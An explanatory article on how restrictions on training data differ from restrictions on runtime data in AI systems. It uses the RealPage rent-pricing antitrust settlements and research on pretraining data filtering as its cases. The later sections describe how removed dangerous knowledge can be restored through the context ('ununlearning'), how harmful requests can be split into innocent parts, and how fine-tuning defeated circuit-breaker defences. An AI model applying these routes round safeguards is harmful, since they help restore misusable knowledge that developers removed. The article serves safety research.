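# Restricting what an AI model learns versus what it can consult at runtime

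## What is the difference between what a model has learned and what it can look up?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Information reaches such a model by two routes. Some of it shapes the model while a developer is building it, in a process called training. The rest arrives later, each time someone uses the finished model, as a question, a document, a database record or a web page. Anyone who wants to keep certain information out of an AI system can try to block either route. A training-time restriction limits the data from which developers make or adjust a model. A runtime restriction limits the data that a finished model can receive or look up while it produces an output. (Engineers also call runtime "inference time".)

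Learning and lookup already have separate names in law. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", and input data as data the system receives or acquires and bases an output on. In the United States, the government's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, sets different rules for "model training" and "runtime operation", according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025).

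### How training turns data into weights

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units with connections running from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. Before training, the weights are close to random. To train a language model, software has the network predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

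Training produces the weights, which hold whatever the model has learned. The model does not contain the training documents as files, so it would run as before if a developer deleted every one of them. What the model learned from a given document is generally spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so an engineer cannot remove it the way they would delete a database entry.

Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of its Claude models, calls the knowledge in a model's weights "parametric memory". It describes the ability to recite facts as a side effect of training models to predict text. Models can also reproduce some training text nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

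Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images for a model that will be used in hospitals. It changes the weights by the same mechanism as pre-training, so a training-time restriction that ignores it is incomplete. To keep material out of the weights, developers can remove it from the data before training (data filtering) or try to change the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the material (unlearning). Because the weights do not update as the world changes, every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

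### What reaches a finished model at runtime

A model computes its output from its weights and a context, which is everything it receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier parts of the conversation, documents, and the results of any searches. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a "working memory", distinct from the body of text used in training. Anthropic's current flagship models accept a context of up to a million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three and a half English characters), or roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so the context leaves no trace in them once the answer is complete.

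Some of the context comes from the user, and much of the rest comes from software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The passwords and search tools are part of the system rather than the model, so a company can comply with a runtime restriction by changing permissions or databases without changing the weights.

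Models often look things up in a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents or records outside the weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering with the help of passages from such a store. In a typical version, software converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's context alongside the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the method its name and described a system that joined a language model to an index of Wikipedia. An operator can inspect what that system retrieved and update its knowledge by swapping in a newer index, without retraining the model.

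Web search extends the same idea to the open internet. Tools extend it to other systems, such as a company's booking database. The model writes a request, the surrounding software runs it, and the result goes into the context.

Saved memory is also a runtime source, despite its name. When a chatbot "remembers" a user's preferences, the software has usually saved a written note after one conversation and inserted it at the start of another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. It also warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. The same item can be in several runtime sources at once, so a restriction that removes it from one may leave it in the others.

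Let D stand for the training data and S for all the outside sources that a system can search. Then:

```
weights = Train(D)
context = Retrieve(query, S)
output  = Model(weights, query, context)
```

A training-time restriction removes items from D, and a runtime restriction removes them from S. The notation separates the query from the rest of the context because the user supplies the query. A user can therefore paste a forbidden document into it, and a runtime restriction that covers only S does not stop this. Removing an item from S affects the next output that would have drawn on it, but removing one from D has no effect until someone retrains the model, because the existing weights came from the old D.

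### A rival's rent, learned or looked up

Suppose a landlord uses a program to price one-bedroom apartments and needs 15 applications a month. A rival nearby has just signed a lease at $2,000 a month. That rent is nonpublic data because it is competitively sensitive information about a firm and the public cannot readily obtain it. From many past leases, the program has learned that the landlord receives 20 applications a month when it matches the rival's rent, and that every $100 above the rival's rent reduces that number by five.

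If the lease is available at runtime but was never in the training data, the program looks up $2,000, applies the rule and recommends $2,100. If the rival signs the next lease at $2,200, the program recommends $2,300 as soon as the new record is in the store, with no change to the weights.

If the program has not learned the lease and cannot look it up, it still has its rule but no rival's rent to put into it. It has to use the landlord's own vacancies or an estimate of what the rival charges.

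Rule-makers have the most trouble with a lease that was in the training data but is no longer available at runtime. How much of the lease the model retains depends on the kind of model. In a small pricing model like this one, a single lease among millions changes the learned numbers very slightly, and there is no practical way to recover the $2,000 rent from them. A large language model trained on text in which the rent appeared several times might produce the figure on request, but it would still give $2,000 after the rival had moved to $2,200.

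Finally, the lease may be both learned and available, and removing one copy leaves the other in place. If the two copies agree, the second adds little. But they can disagree, for example if the weights hold $2,000 and a newer record lists $2,200. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this "context-memory conflict". The model's output may follow either copy, so putting the right record into the context does not guarantee the right answer.

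### Facts and rules learned from many facts

The $2,000 in this example is a fact, while the loss of five applications for every $100 is a rule the program derived from thousands of facts. Retraining the program without the rival's lease would leave the rule almost unchanged. Removing the lease from the retrieval store would not change the rule at all, but the program would lack the number it needs. To weaken the rule through the training data, a regulator would have to exclude a large share of all the leases, and even then the program might learn a similar but rougher rule from the landlord's own records.

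RealPage's AI Revenue Management product is a commercial example. According to the government's amended complaint against RealPage in the Federal Register (2025), the company trained the product on millions of signed leases, rental applications and similar records. This produced "learned parameters", which the complaint likens to the coefficients of a regression (the numbers in a fitted statistical formula). RealPage used the same parameters for every client of the product in the country and generally retrained three or four times a year. Each night the software applied them to each property's current records. The Justice Department describes trained models that produce probabilities, not a list of rents. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit, and two others predict how likely an expiring lease is to be renewed.

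A system can work out rules at runtime as well as in training. The complaint also describes how the software estimated elasticity, RealPage's word for how demand changes when the rent changes. During each nightly pricing run, it drew a response curve for every floor plan from the nonpublic leases of comparable properties. That curve is a rule about tenants that the software worked out at runtime from records it had looked up. Similarly, if a user gives a language model fifty past rent increases and the number of tenants who left after each, the model can often pick up the pattern and apply it to a new case within a single answer. A runtime restriction can therefore take away a rule as well as a fact, if the system was computing the rule at runtime.

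### Where the boundary blurs

Suppose the landlord's program is barred from looking up the rival's rent at runtime, but its developer may fine-tune it every night on the previous day's leases. The program then gets information about the rival through its weights, one day late. It might not learn the details of a single lease, but it would probably learn the general level of rents on that street. One way to prevent this is a data-age rule, which permits the use of data only after a set time has passed.

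Retraining a model every few hours is already practical. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its Composer model on customers' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into a signal of success or failure, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it.

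In test-time training, a system changes its weights during use, sometimes for a single query. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the division between training and inference is giving way to "a continuum of update timescales". Another survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), proposes persistence as the test, meaning whether information from one use carries over and influences later behaviour. This test is helpful, but it does not show where the information is stored. A saved note and an altered weight both persist, but usually a user can delete only the note on its own.

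What a user types into a chatbot can later become something the model has learned. When a landlord enters a rival's rent, it is at first only in the model's context. But the company stores the conversation, and if it later trains on stored conversations, the rent becomes training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI provides separate controls for memory and training. Switching off memory stops ChatGPT from using old chats to personalise new ones, but OpenAI may still train on those chats. Switching off "Improve the model for everyone" stops the training but leaves memory on.

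Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, which leading laboratories apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The student's developer may never have had the teacher's training data, but *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if the teacher can reproduce that data, training on its outputs exposes the student to it. The outputs can also include information that the teacher only looked up. If an answer quotes the $2,000 from a retrieval store, that figure becomes part of the student's training text.

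A developer could search the student model's training data for quoted rents and delete them. Learned knowledge is harder to catch. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that it can pass to a student even through strings of numbers, written by the teacher model, that have no visible link to the subject. Anyone drafting a training-time restriction has to decide whether it covers the outputs of other models trained on the restricted data.

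### Public information as a substitute

Public information can substitute for withheld data both at runtime and in training. The rival's signed rent is confidential, but the rival's website may advertise the same kind of apartment at $2,050. Using that price, the landlord's program recommends $2,150, which is $50 away from what it would have recommended with the confidential figure. A developer without access to any confidential lease could also train a model on years of public listings, using how long each stayed up at each price to learn a rule about how tenants respond. Another RealPage product, Lease Rent Options, relied mainly on details about rivals that landlords typed in each week. According to the complaint in the Federal Register, landlords took some of these details from public websites and got others by more questionable means, such as asking their competitors.

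How well advertised rents substitute for rivals' records depends on the lease. Advertised rents leave out discounts that a landlord grants when the tenant signs, and according to the complaint, landlords do not publish even the asking rent for a lease renewal. A restriction on rivals' records would therefore hinder the program little when it prices a new lease next to a building that advertises accurately, but much more when it prices a renewal.

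## How do US antitrust settlements separate training from runtime?

The US government's case against RealPage produced one set of data rules for building a pricing model and a stricter set for running it. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in August 2024. In January 2025 they added six apartment management companies as defendants, several of which have since settled too. Each settlement is a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed to. RealPage settled without a trial and without admitting that it had broken the law.

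### What the government alleged

According to the Justice Department, competing landlords supplied RealPage with rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and estimates of occupancy. RealPage's software pulled these records from the programs landlords use to collect rent and track maintenance. RealPage trained the models in AI Revenue Management on the records and drew on them again whenever that product or another one, YieldStar, recommended a rent. A new lease at one building could therefore influence the price at a building across the street, even if the two landlords had never spoken.

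The government made two claims about agreements under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against restraints of trade. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share sensitive information. It also alleged that the landlords, by adopting the software as RealPage had designed it, had agreed to align their prices. Part of the case for alignment rested on features of the software that involved no learning. For example, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor that it calculated from competitors' figures, but it could go above the matching ceiling. (A further claim, under section 2, accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software.)

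Limits on data directly address information sharing. They do less to address price alignment, because two landlords can follow the same pricing rule without seeing each other's records.

### How the judgment defines the two phases

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for RealPage defines "Model Training" as any process of analysing data, including machine learning and regression, to create or adjust a model or algorithm so that it predicts more accurately. It defines "Runtime Operation" as "any action taken by a Revenue Management Product while it runs", except training. A revenue management product is software that generates or recommends rents. The stricter rules apply to runtime, so they cover everything the running software does other than training.

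The words "or adjust" cover the nightly fine-tuning described in the previous section. If RealPage updated a model every night on the previous day's leases, the update would count as training, and the leases would be too recent to use.

The nightly response curves for each floor plan (a group of similar units in one building) are harder to classify. The software draws them at runtime, but the judgment describes such a curve as representing a "price elasticity model", so RealPage could argue that drawing one creates a model and that the looser training rules apply. The judgment avoids this argument by covering the data behind the curves in a separate paragraph, IV.C, which the Justice Department treats as an exception to the runtime rules.

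The rules also depend on whose data it is and how RealPage got it. Nonpublic data includes signed rents, discounts, applications, vacancies, lease end dates and the settings a landlord chooses in the software. Public data is what the general public can readily get, such as an asking rent on a website. It also includes the asking price a leasing office gives to anyone who plausibly presents as a renter.

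The judgment treats two kinds of information about other owners' buildings very differently. "Unaffiliated Property Data" is, roughly, the nonpublic records that RealPage holds from its other clients. "Owner Inputted Data" is what a landlord types into the software about buildings with a different owner.

### Other owners' records at runtime

Paragraph IV.A.1 bars RealPage from using other owners' records at runtime, whether current or historical, so even a rival's rent from 2015 cannot enter a recommendation. Paragraph IV.B also forbids RealPage to make these records available to landlords through its pricing products, regardless of form, aggregation, anonymisation or age. For example, RealPage cannot show a landlord the average of ten rivals' rents.

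There are two exceptions. One is for new buildings, which lack the history the software needs to draw a response curve. Under paragraph IV.C, RealPage must first look for comparable records from another building with the same owner. If there are none, it may use a different owner's records until the new building has two years of its own. Those records must come from outside the building's metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same records for competing owners within that area.

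Paragraph IV.C sets no minimum age for borrowed records; the safeguard is geographic distance. A landlord in Nashville can benefit from current leases in Denver, but those leases contain little information about rents in the building across the street.

The other exception concerns market surveys, in which RealPage collected figures from landlords by phone, email and similar means. Paragraph IV.D bans new surveys for pricing purposes, and paragraph IV.E bans the use of results that RealPage collected after September 30, 2024. RealPage may still use older results. The Justice Department explains that it wanted to avoid disrupting parts of the software that pose no threat to competition. RealPage cannot update the older results, so they should matter less each year.

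### Other owners' records in training

Paragraph IV.A.3, which covers training, begins with a similar ban but makes a much larger exception. RealPage may use other owners' records that are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, a limit that reflects how long most leases last. RealPage can therefore train its model on rents that it can never use when generating a recommendation.

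Paragraph IV.A.4 restricts the use of rent data further. AI Revenue Management has three models. AI Demand predicts applications. AI Supply I predicts renewals before the landlord has approved a renewal rent, and AI Supply II predicts them afterwards.

AI Supply II is the only model that RealPage may train on other owners' rents. That model needs to relate renewals to the rent on offer, which is not public. Apart from the borrowing that paragraph IV.C allows, RealPage may not use other owners' rents for anything else in its pricing products, such as calculating a market average or ranking a building against its competitors.

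This would affect the rule in the earlier example, in which the landlord lost five applications a month for every $100 its rent was above the rival's. Such a rule would naturally belong in AI Demand, which RealPage can no longer train on other owners' signed rents. RealPage can still train AI Demand on those owners' year-old application counts, and paragraph IV.A does not appear to stop it from pairing those counts with the rents that the same buildings were advertising at the time. The result would be a rougher rule about how tenants respond to price.

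Paragraph IV.A.5 limits what a model can learn about particular places. A model that RealPage trains on other owners' records must not identify geographic effects below the national level, although the three existing models may identify state-level effects. For example, AI Supply II could learn that tenants in Tennessee are more likely to renew than tenants elsewhere, but it could not learn the same about Nashville. The Justice Department reasons that states tend to be larger than the local markets where landlords compete, so a statewide pattern is unlikely to help them coordinate.

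The geographic limit applies to the whole of any model trained on rivals' records, whatever other data went into it. RealPage could not avoid the limit by adding detailed local listings to such a model, but it could build a separate local model from public data alone.

Finally, paragraph IV.A.6 requires RealPage to retrain any model whose training data breaks these rules, so deleting recent leases from its databases would not have been enough. RealPage had 180 days to comply after the court entered a preliminary order called a stipulation.

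### One floor plan under the rules

Suppose the landlord in the earlier example is pricing one-bedroom apartments in an established Nashville building, and the rival across the street also uses RealPage. The table shows how the judgment applies to information that might help set the rents.

| Information | Can it train the shared models? | Can it enter today's recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own recent leases | No, because other landlords use the same models | Yes |
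| The rent the rival advertises | Yes | Yes |
| The lease the rival signed last month | No | No |
| The rent on a rival's lease that ended in 2024 | Only AI Supply II | No |
| The rival's application counts from 2024 | Yes, all three models | No |
| A rival's rent that the landlord typed in | No, at any age | Yes, for this landlord's buildings |
| A rival's rent that a third landlord typed in | No, at any age | No |
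| Current leases from another owner in Denver | No | No, but yes for a new building with no comparable sibling |
| RealPage survey results from early 2024 | Only under the rules for other owners' records | Yes, in limited uses |

The age limit seems to apply even to the landlord's own leases in the first row, unless RealPage builds a model for that owner alone. In a shared model, each landlord's leases are another owner's data to all the other landlords.

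The table also shows that the permitted uses of a figure depend on how it reached RealPage. RealPage may use an old rent from another client's records to train a model but not to generate a recommendation, while the reverse is true of a rent that the landlord typed in.

### The landlords' settlements

Some landlords have agreed to stricter training rules than RealPage did. Willow Bridge, a property manager, has its own pricing software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the company bars that software from using nonpublic data from outside companies "in any way", at runtime or in training, with no exception for old data.

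Willow Bridge also manages buildings for many owners, so the settlement limits how it can combine their records. At runtime, it may not pool any nonpublic data across owners. In training, it may not pool rents, discounts, occupancy rates or other pricing terms. The training rule doesn't cover application counts, so even here it is slightly looser than the runtime rule.

Willow Bridge also may not use software licensed from others if it consults other owners' nonpublic data at runtime or if its pricing model has trained on such data. Pinnacle, another large manager, accepted similar terms in September 2026. According to the Justice Department, Pinnacle may not choose an outside product that uses other landlords' sensitive data to recommend rents, or one whose algorithm has trained on data from outside Pinnacle.

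Paragraph V.D of the Willow Bridge settlement allows the company to use any product that complies with the RealPage judgment, even if the product would break the settlement's own stricter rules. As written, those rules would otherwise stop Willow Bridge from using RealPage's retrained software, because AI Supply II can still learn from rivals' old rents. The exception also overrides the rules for Willow Bridge's own software. In practice, the company can choose between a product with no outside nonpublic data and one that follows RealPage's terms.

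It is not obvious why a vendor should be allowed to train on data that cannot be used to train its customers' other products. The Justice Department describes the RealPage terms as specific to the facts of the industry and the software. One likely reason is that RealPage's models depend on pooled records, whereas a large landlord's own software need not. A small landlord may have too few leases to train anything useful, and the Department gave a similar reason for letting new buildings borrow data. It would also have been awkward to bar one landlord from RealPage's product once the government had approved terms under which its competitors could use it.

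Neither reason fits easily with the principle the Department cites, that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' nonpublic data. A model trained on rivals' old rents does supply such insight, though the insight is a year out of date and spread over a whole state. The training exception looks more like a compromise over how much of that insight is harmful than an application of the principle.

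### Can landlords type the data back in?

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger competition policy, sent the government a detailed critique of the RealPage settlement. One of its main objections is that in a city with only a few large landlords, one of them could collect its competitors' plans and type them into the software. RealPage would then be basing its rent recommendations on current nonpublic data after all.

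The Institute overstates the problem when it writes that RealPage can continue to use typed-in data both in training and at runtime. Paragraph IV.A.3 explicitly bars this data from training. The exception for records at least 12 months old covers only the records that RealPage holds from other owners, so typed-in data cannot be used for training, however old it is.

The objection holds at runtime because Paragraph IV.A.1 bans only "Unaffiliated Property Data", a term whose definition excludes anything a landlord types in. The Justice Department maintains that recommendations will use only an owner's own nonpublic data and public information, but the wording does not guarantee this. The gap matters most for Lease Rent Options, the RealPage product built around typed-in figures.

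Paragraph IV.B limits the damage by barring RealPage from passing one owner's typed-in data to another, so each landlord would have to gather the figures separately. Landlords who traded the figures might also be breaking antitrust law, whatever the software did. The American Antitrust Institute accepts this point but doubts that the government can police such exchanges in every local market. A simpler solution would have been to extend the runtime ban to nonpublic typed-in data.

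### Does "Subject Property" mean one building or all of them?

The Institute also finds an ambiguity in the runtime ban. The judgment defines a "Subject Property" as one for which a pricing product provides recommendations, and an "Unaffiliated Property" as one whose owner is different from the Subject Property's. If "Subject Property" means the single building that the software is pricing at that moment, the ban covers every building with a different owner. But if it means all the buildings that RealPage prices, only buildings whose landlords do not use the software count as unaffiliated. RealPage could then keep using all its clients' current leases to generate each client's recommendations.

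The Institute thinks the single-building interpretation is probably correct, and the text supports it more strongly than the Institute suggests. "Unaffiliated Property Data" is data from Subject Properties that are also Unaffiliated Properties. If every client's building were a Subject Property and none could be unaffiliated, no such data would exist and the restrictions on it would have no effect. Paragraph IV.C would also be unnecessary, since RealPage would not need permission to borrow a client's records for a new building.

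Another weakness of this definition is that, read literally, it may exclude owners who use RealPage only for record-keeping and have no pricing software, because none of their buildings is a Subject Property. The runtime ban would then not cover their leases, even if RealPage held them.

The Institute worries that a company will exploit any such uncertainty, and it cites the government's long struggle to enforce a 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster. The RealPage judgment offers some protection because Paragraph XIII.C directs the court to interpret the terms in light of their purpose of restoring competition. The court may also enforce a reasonably detailed provision even if its wording is ambiguous. RealPage would struggle to defend an interpretation that allowed the conduct the case was about, but clearer definitions would have made the argument unnecessary.

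### Can a shared rule align prices without shared data?

The Institute's most serious objection would remain even if RealPage followed every data rule. Suppose RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every client in a city. Each landlord could guess that its competitors had received similar advice and raise rents by 10%, expecting them to do much the same. Rents would rise across the city even though the software had used no nonpublic data in training or at runtime.

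The judgment does limit some shared pricing rules. When a building has too little history, RealPage sometimes uses a "synthetic curve", a demand or supply curve created without any nonpublic data. Paragraph IV.C forbids RealPage to use the same synthetic curve for different owners in one metropolitan area. This ban applies even though no restricted data is involved, so the drafters clearly recognised that a common rule can align prices.

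Other paragraphs change how the software turns predictions into prices. RealPage must let recommendations fall below the price floor as far as they can rise above the ceiling. Daily price increases and decreases must have the same percentage limit, which the landlord chooses. RealPage may not pay landlords to accept its recommendations or make it harder to reject them. When a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, the software may use only that building's own information to raise the rent.

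These terms remove specific ways of raising rents, but RealPage's clients can still share the same three models. The data rules don't stop those models from recommending rents above the competitive level. The American Antitrust Institute therefore wants the government to keep tracking rents in the affected cities and to reopen the case if they stay too high. The judgment lets the government do that for five years if it decides the terms have not fully repaired the harm.

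In the Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published in May, government lawyers addressed eight comments on the settlement and stood by it.

### Where the cases stand

The court must decide that a federal antitrust settlement is in the public interest before entering it as a final judgment. The court had apparently not yet entered the RealPage judgment by July 2026, since the Willow Bridge settlement that month still made one permission conditional on that judgment's entry. The stipulation requires RealPage to follow the proposed terms in the meantime.

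The landlords' cases are at different stages:

- Cortland was the first to settle, in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comment* (2025) dealt with the only comment on its terms that May.
- Greystar settled in August 2025, and the court has since issued the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment*.
- LivCor reached a proposed settlement with the federal government in December 2025. It also settled with nine states for $7 million, and a judge entered that agreement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).
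- Willow Bridge and Pinnacle filed their proposed federal settlements in July and September 2026.

Some states that sued RealPage alongside the federal government have not dropped their claims. The company argued that its federal settlement had made those claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject that argument.

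Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reported in November, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that the court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million.

### A remedy that grants access

An antitrust remedy can also do the opposite and give competitors data that a dominant firm has kept to itself. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualifying competitors some of the data in its search index and some of its records of how users interact with results. The order came in United States v. Google, the government's case over internet search. It also required Google to offer those competitors syndication, in which one search engine answers its users' queries with results from another.

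The two parts of the order correspond roughly to learning and lookup. A competitor can use the index and interaction data to build and train its own search engine, which takes time. Syndicated results help it answer queries now, but only while the arrangement lasts. In RealPage's case, the government was most concerned with cutting off what the software could look up, because current access to rivals' records was the main harm. In Google's case, a competitor that could only look up Google's results would remain dependent on Google, so the order also had to help it learn.

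## Can a model use information it never learned if it receives it at runtime?

Researchers can measure how well lookup substitutes for learning in a language model. They train the model without certain material, confirm that it lacks the knowledge, and then place the material in its context. If the material is a fact or a short passage, the model usually does about as well as one that trained on it. Long procedures are harder to pick up this way, and skills that take practice are harder still.

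### How developers filter training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed public accounts of data filtering. They wanted to train a language model without certain biological knowledge that could be seriously misused.

The team first had to define the topic precisely enough for software to recognise it. They used a harmless stand-in made up of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related science, and 24,453 research papers that the test's creators had collected on the same subjects.

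The team next had to classify hundreds of millions of training documents, so it used a quick check followed by a more careful one. A language model listed 6,178 technical terms from the papers. The roughly nine in ten documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then scored the rest. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

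Deleting the flagged documents would have left less text to train on, which alone can make a model worse. The team therefore trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount. In one version, they also replaced deleted documents with others that contained the listed terms but had been approved by the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant.

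Finally, they trained each model from scratch and tested both the target knowledge and general ability. The general test was needed because a filter that ruined the model would also produce a low score on the target knowledge. The team also had to fix the target test, WMDP-Bio, because always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, while guessing should score 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they ran a second version in which the model is never shown the options together and software compares the probability the model assigns to each.

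### What filtering takes out of a model

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The "strong" filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The "weak" filter applied the same rule in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of the documents.

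| Model | Target knowledge, multiple choice | Target knowledge, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the model could not compare the options, both filters lowered its score to about chance. The multiple-choice scores stayed nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because a model can rule out some options without knowing the subject. The filters barely changed the model's general ability.

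Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The score on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the filtered model lost 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. They found no significant loss on general tests.

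Their results also show that choosing a classifier is hard. The most accurate one on artificial test documents was a large model that followed written instructions. When the team added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They did not study how much knowledge a user could restore through the context, leaving that for later work.

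Removing whole documents is also imprecise, since a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from occasional quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They tested this on medicine, a harmless subject, using models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while doing slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects. The largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

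These experiments all concern knowledge, and filtering seems to work less well on general tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, while producing toxic language doesn't require precise knowledge.

### Giving the withheld text back

A model's low score without the material doesn't show how well it would do with it. To find out, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the papers on their filtered topic and had another language model write multiple-choice questions about them. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, but that anyone else would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model then took the test twice, first "closed-book" and then "open-book", with the relevant abstract in its context.

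EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* work, reports in a blog post that the filtered model scored near chance in the closed-book test. With the abstract in its context, the model scored close to the unfiltered one. A small gap remained, possibly because models do best when they combine what is in their weights with what is in their context.

So the filter removed the knowledge from the weights but left the model able to read about the subject. However, the open-book test was about as easy as such a test can be. The model received exactly the right abstract with nothing misleading beside it, a condition that EleutherAI compares to "RAG with perfect retrieval", and the abstract stated each answer. We can't conclude from this test whether a filtered model could combine fifty papers into a working plan.

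### The "UnUnlearning" argument

A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that something like this was bound to happen. They were writing about unlearning, and "ununlearning" is their word for using the context to give a model knowledge that its developer removed or never included. Their argument applies equally to filtering and can be set out as follows:

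1. No method of removing knowledge from a model can do better than never training on it.
2. A model that never trained on a forbidden concept still has the ordinary knowledge from which the concept is built, because permitted tasks need that knowledge too.
3. A language model can learn a new concept from a description in its context.
4. A user can supply the description.

A user can therefore get the model to reason about the forbidden concept no matter how thoroughly the developer removed it. To prevent this, the developer must also control what enters and leaves the model at runtime.

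The paper's example is a model that knows about cats and zebras but must not know about tigers. The developer deletes everything about tigers, but can't delete the concepts "big" and "striped" without damaging what the model knows about zebras. A user can then reintroduce the concept of a tiger by writing that it is a big striped cat.

Recent work on chess supports the second premise. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models only on games in which no player was ever in check. They then tested the models on the first check in unseen games. The models ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with full training. Training on ordinary positions had taught the models most of what they needed to choose a good legal reply to a check.

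The small chess models had more trouble with the rule that a player must answer a check at all. In a related experiment, a model that saw checks in its games but received no training on the replies put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. A user could state that rule in a sentence, but the experiment did not test whether these models could use it.

The third premise is less secure, because a developer can train a model to handle a topic badly. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model further so that its internal processing is disrupted whenever the topic comes up. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models did poorly even when given the abstract. Changes to the weights can therefore restrict what a model does with its context, at least for a while. But every defence failed when the team fine-tuned the models on the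 topic and then supplied the abstract.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that runtime controls also have weaknesses. A query may be harmful in one setting and harmless in another, and a user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. Even a refusal can confirm that a particular recipe is worth pursuing. They conclude that developers need content controls at runtime, but they don't claim that such controls will be enough.

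The argument applies only when the aim is to stop a model from doing something. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy. If someone has their medical records removed from a model, the removal hasn't failed just because the model can discuss those records when the same person pastes them in.

### A single fact

How far the third premise holds depends on what the model is missing. Single facts are the easiest case. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested this case by using software to replace the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, so the model could learn how sentences work without learning who did what. They also trained an ordinary model of the same size on the original text for comparison.

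They then tested both models on LAMA, a collection of simple factual questions. Without help, the model trained on placeholders answered 3.9% correctly and the ordinary model 34.7%. When the context included a passage with the answer, the model trained on placeholders did slightly better than the ordinary model, with 48.5% correct compared with 43.2%.

The same pattern appeared with search. The team gave both kinds of model access to a Wikipedia search and asked them questions from two standard sets. The model without names scored 44.9% on one set and 63.4% on the other, compared with 35.7% and 52.8% for the ordinary model. One likely reason is that it had memorized less that could conflict with the retrieved passage. But search helps only if it finds the right text. In one comparison, the model without names scored 89.4 when the results included the needed passage and 62.7 when they did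 not.

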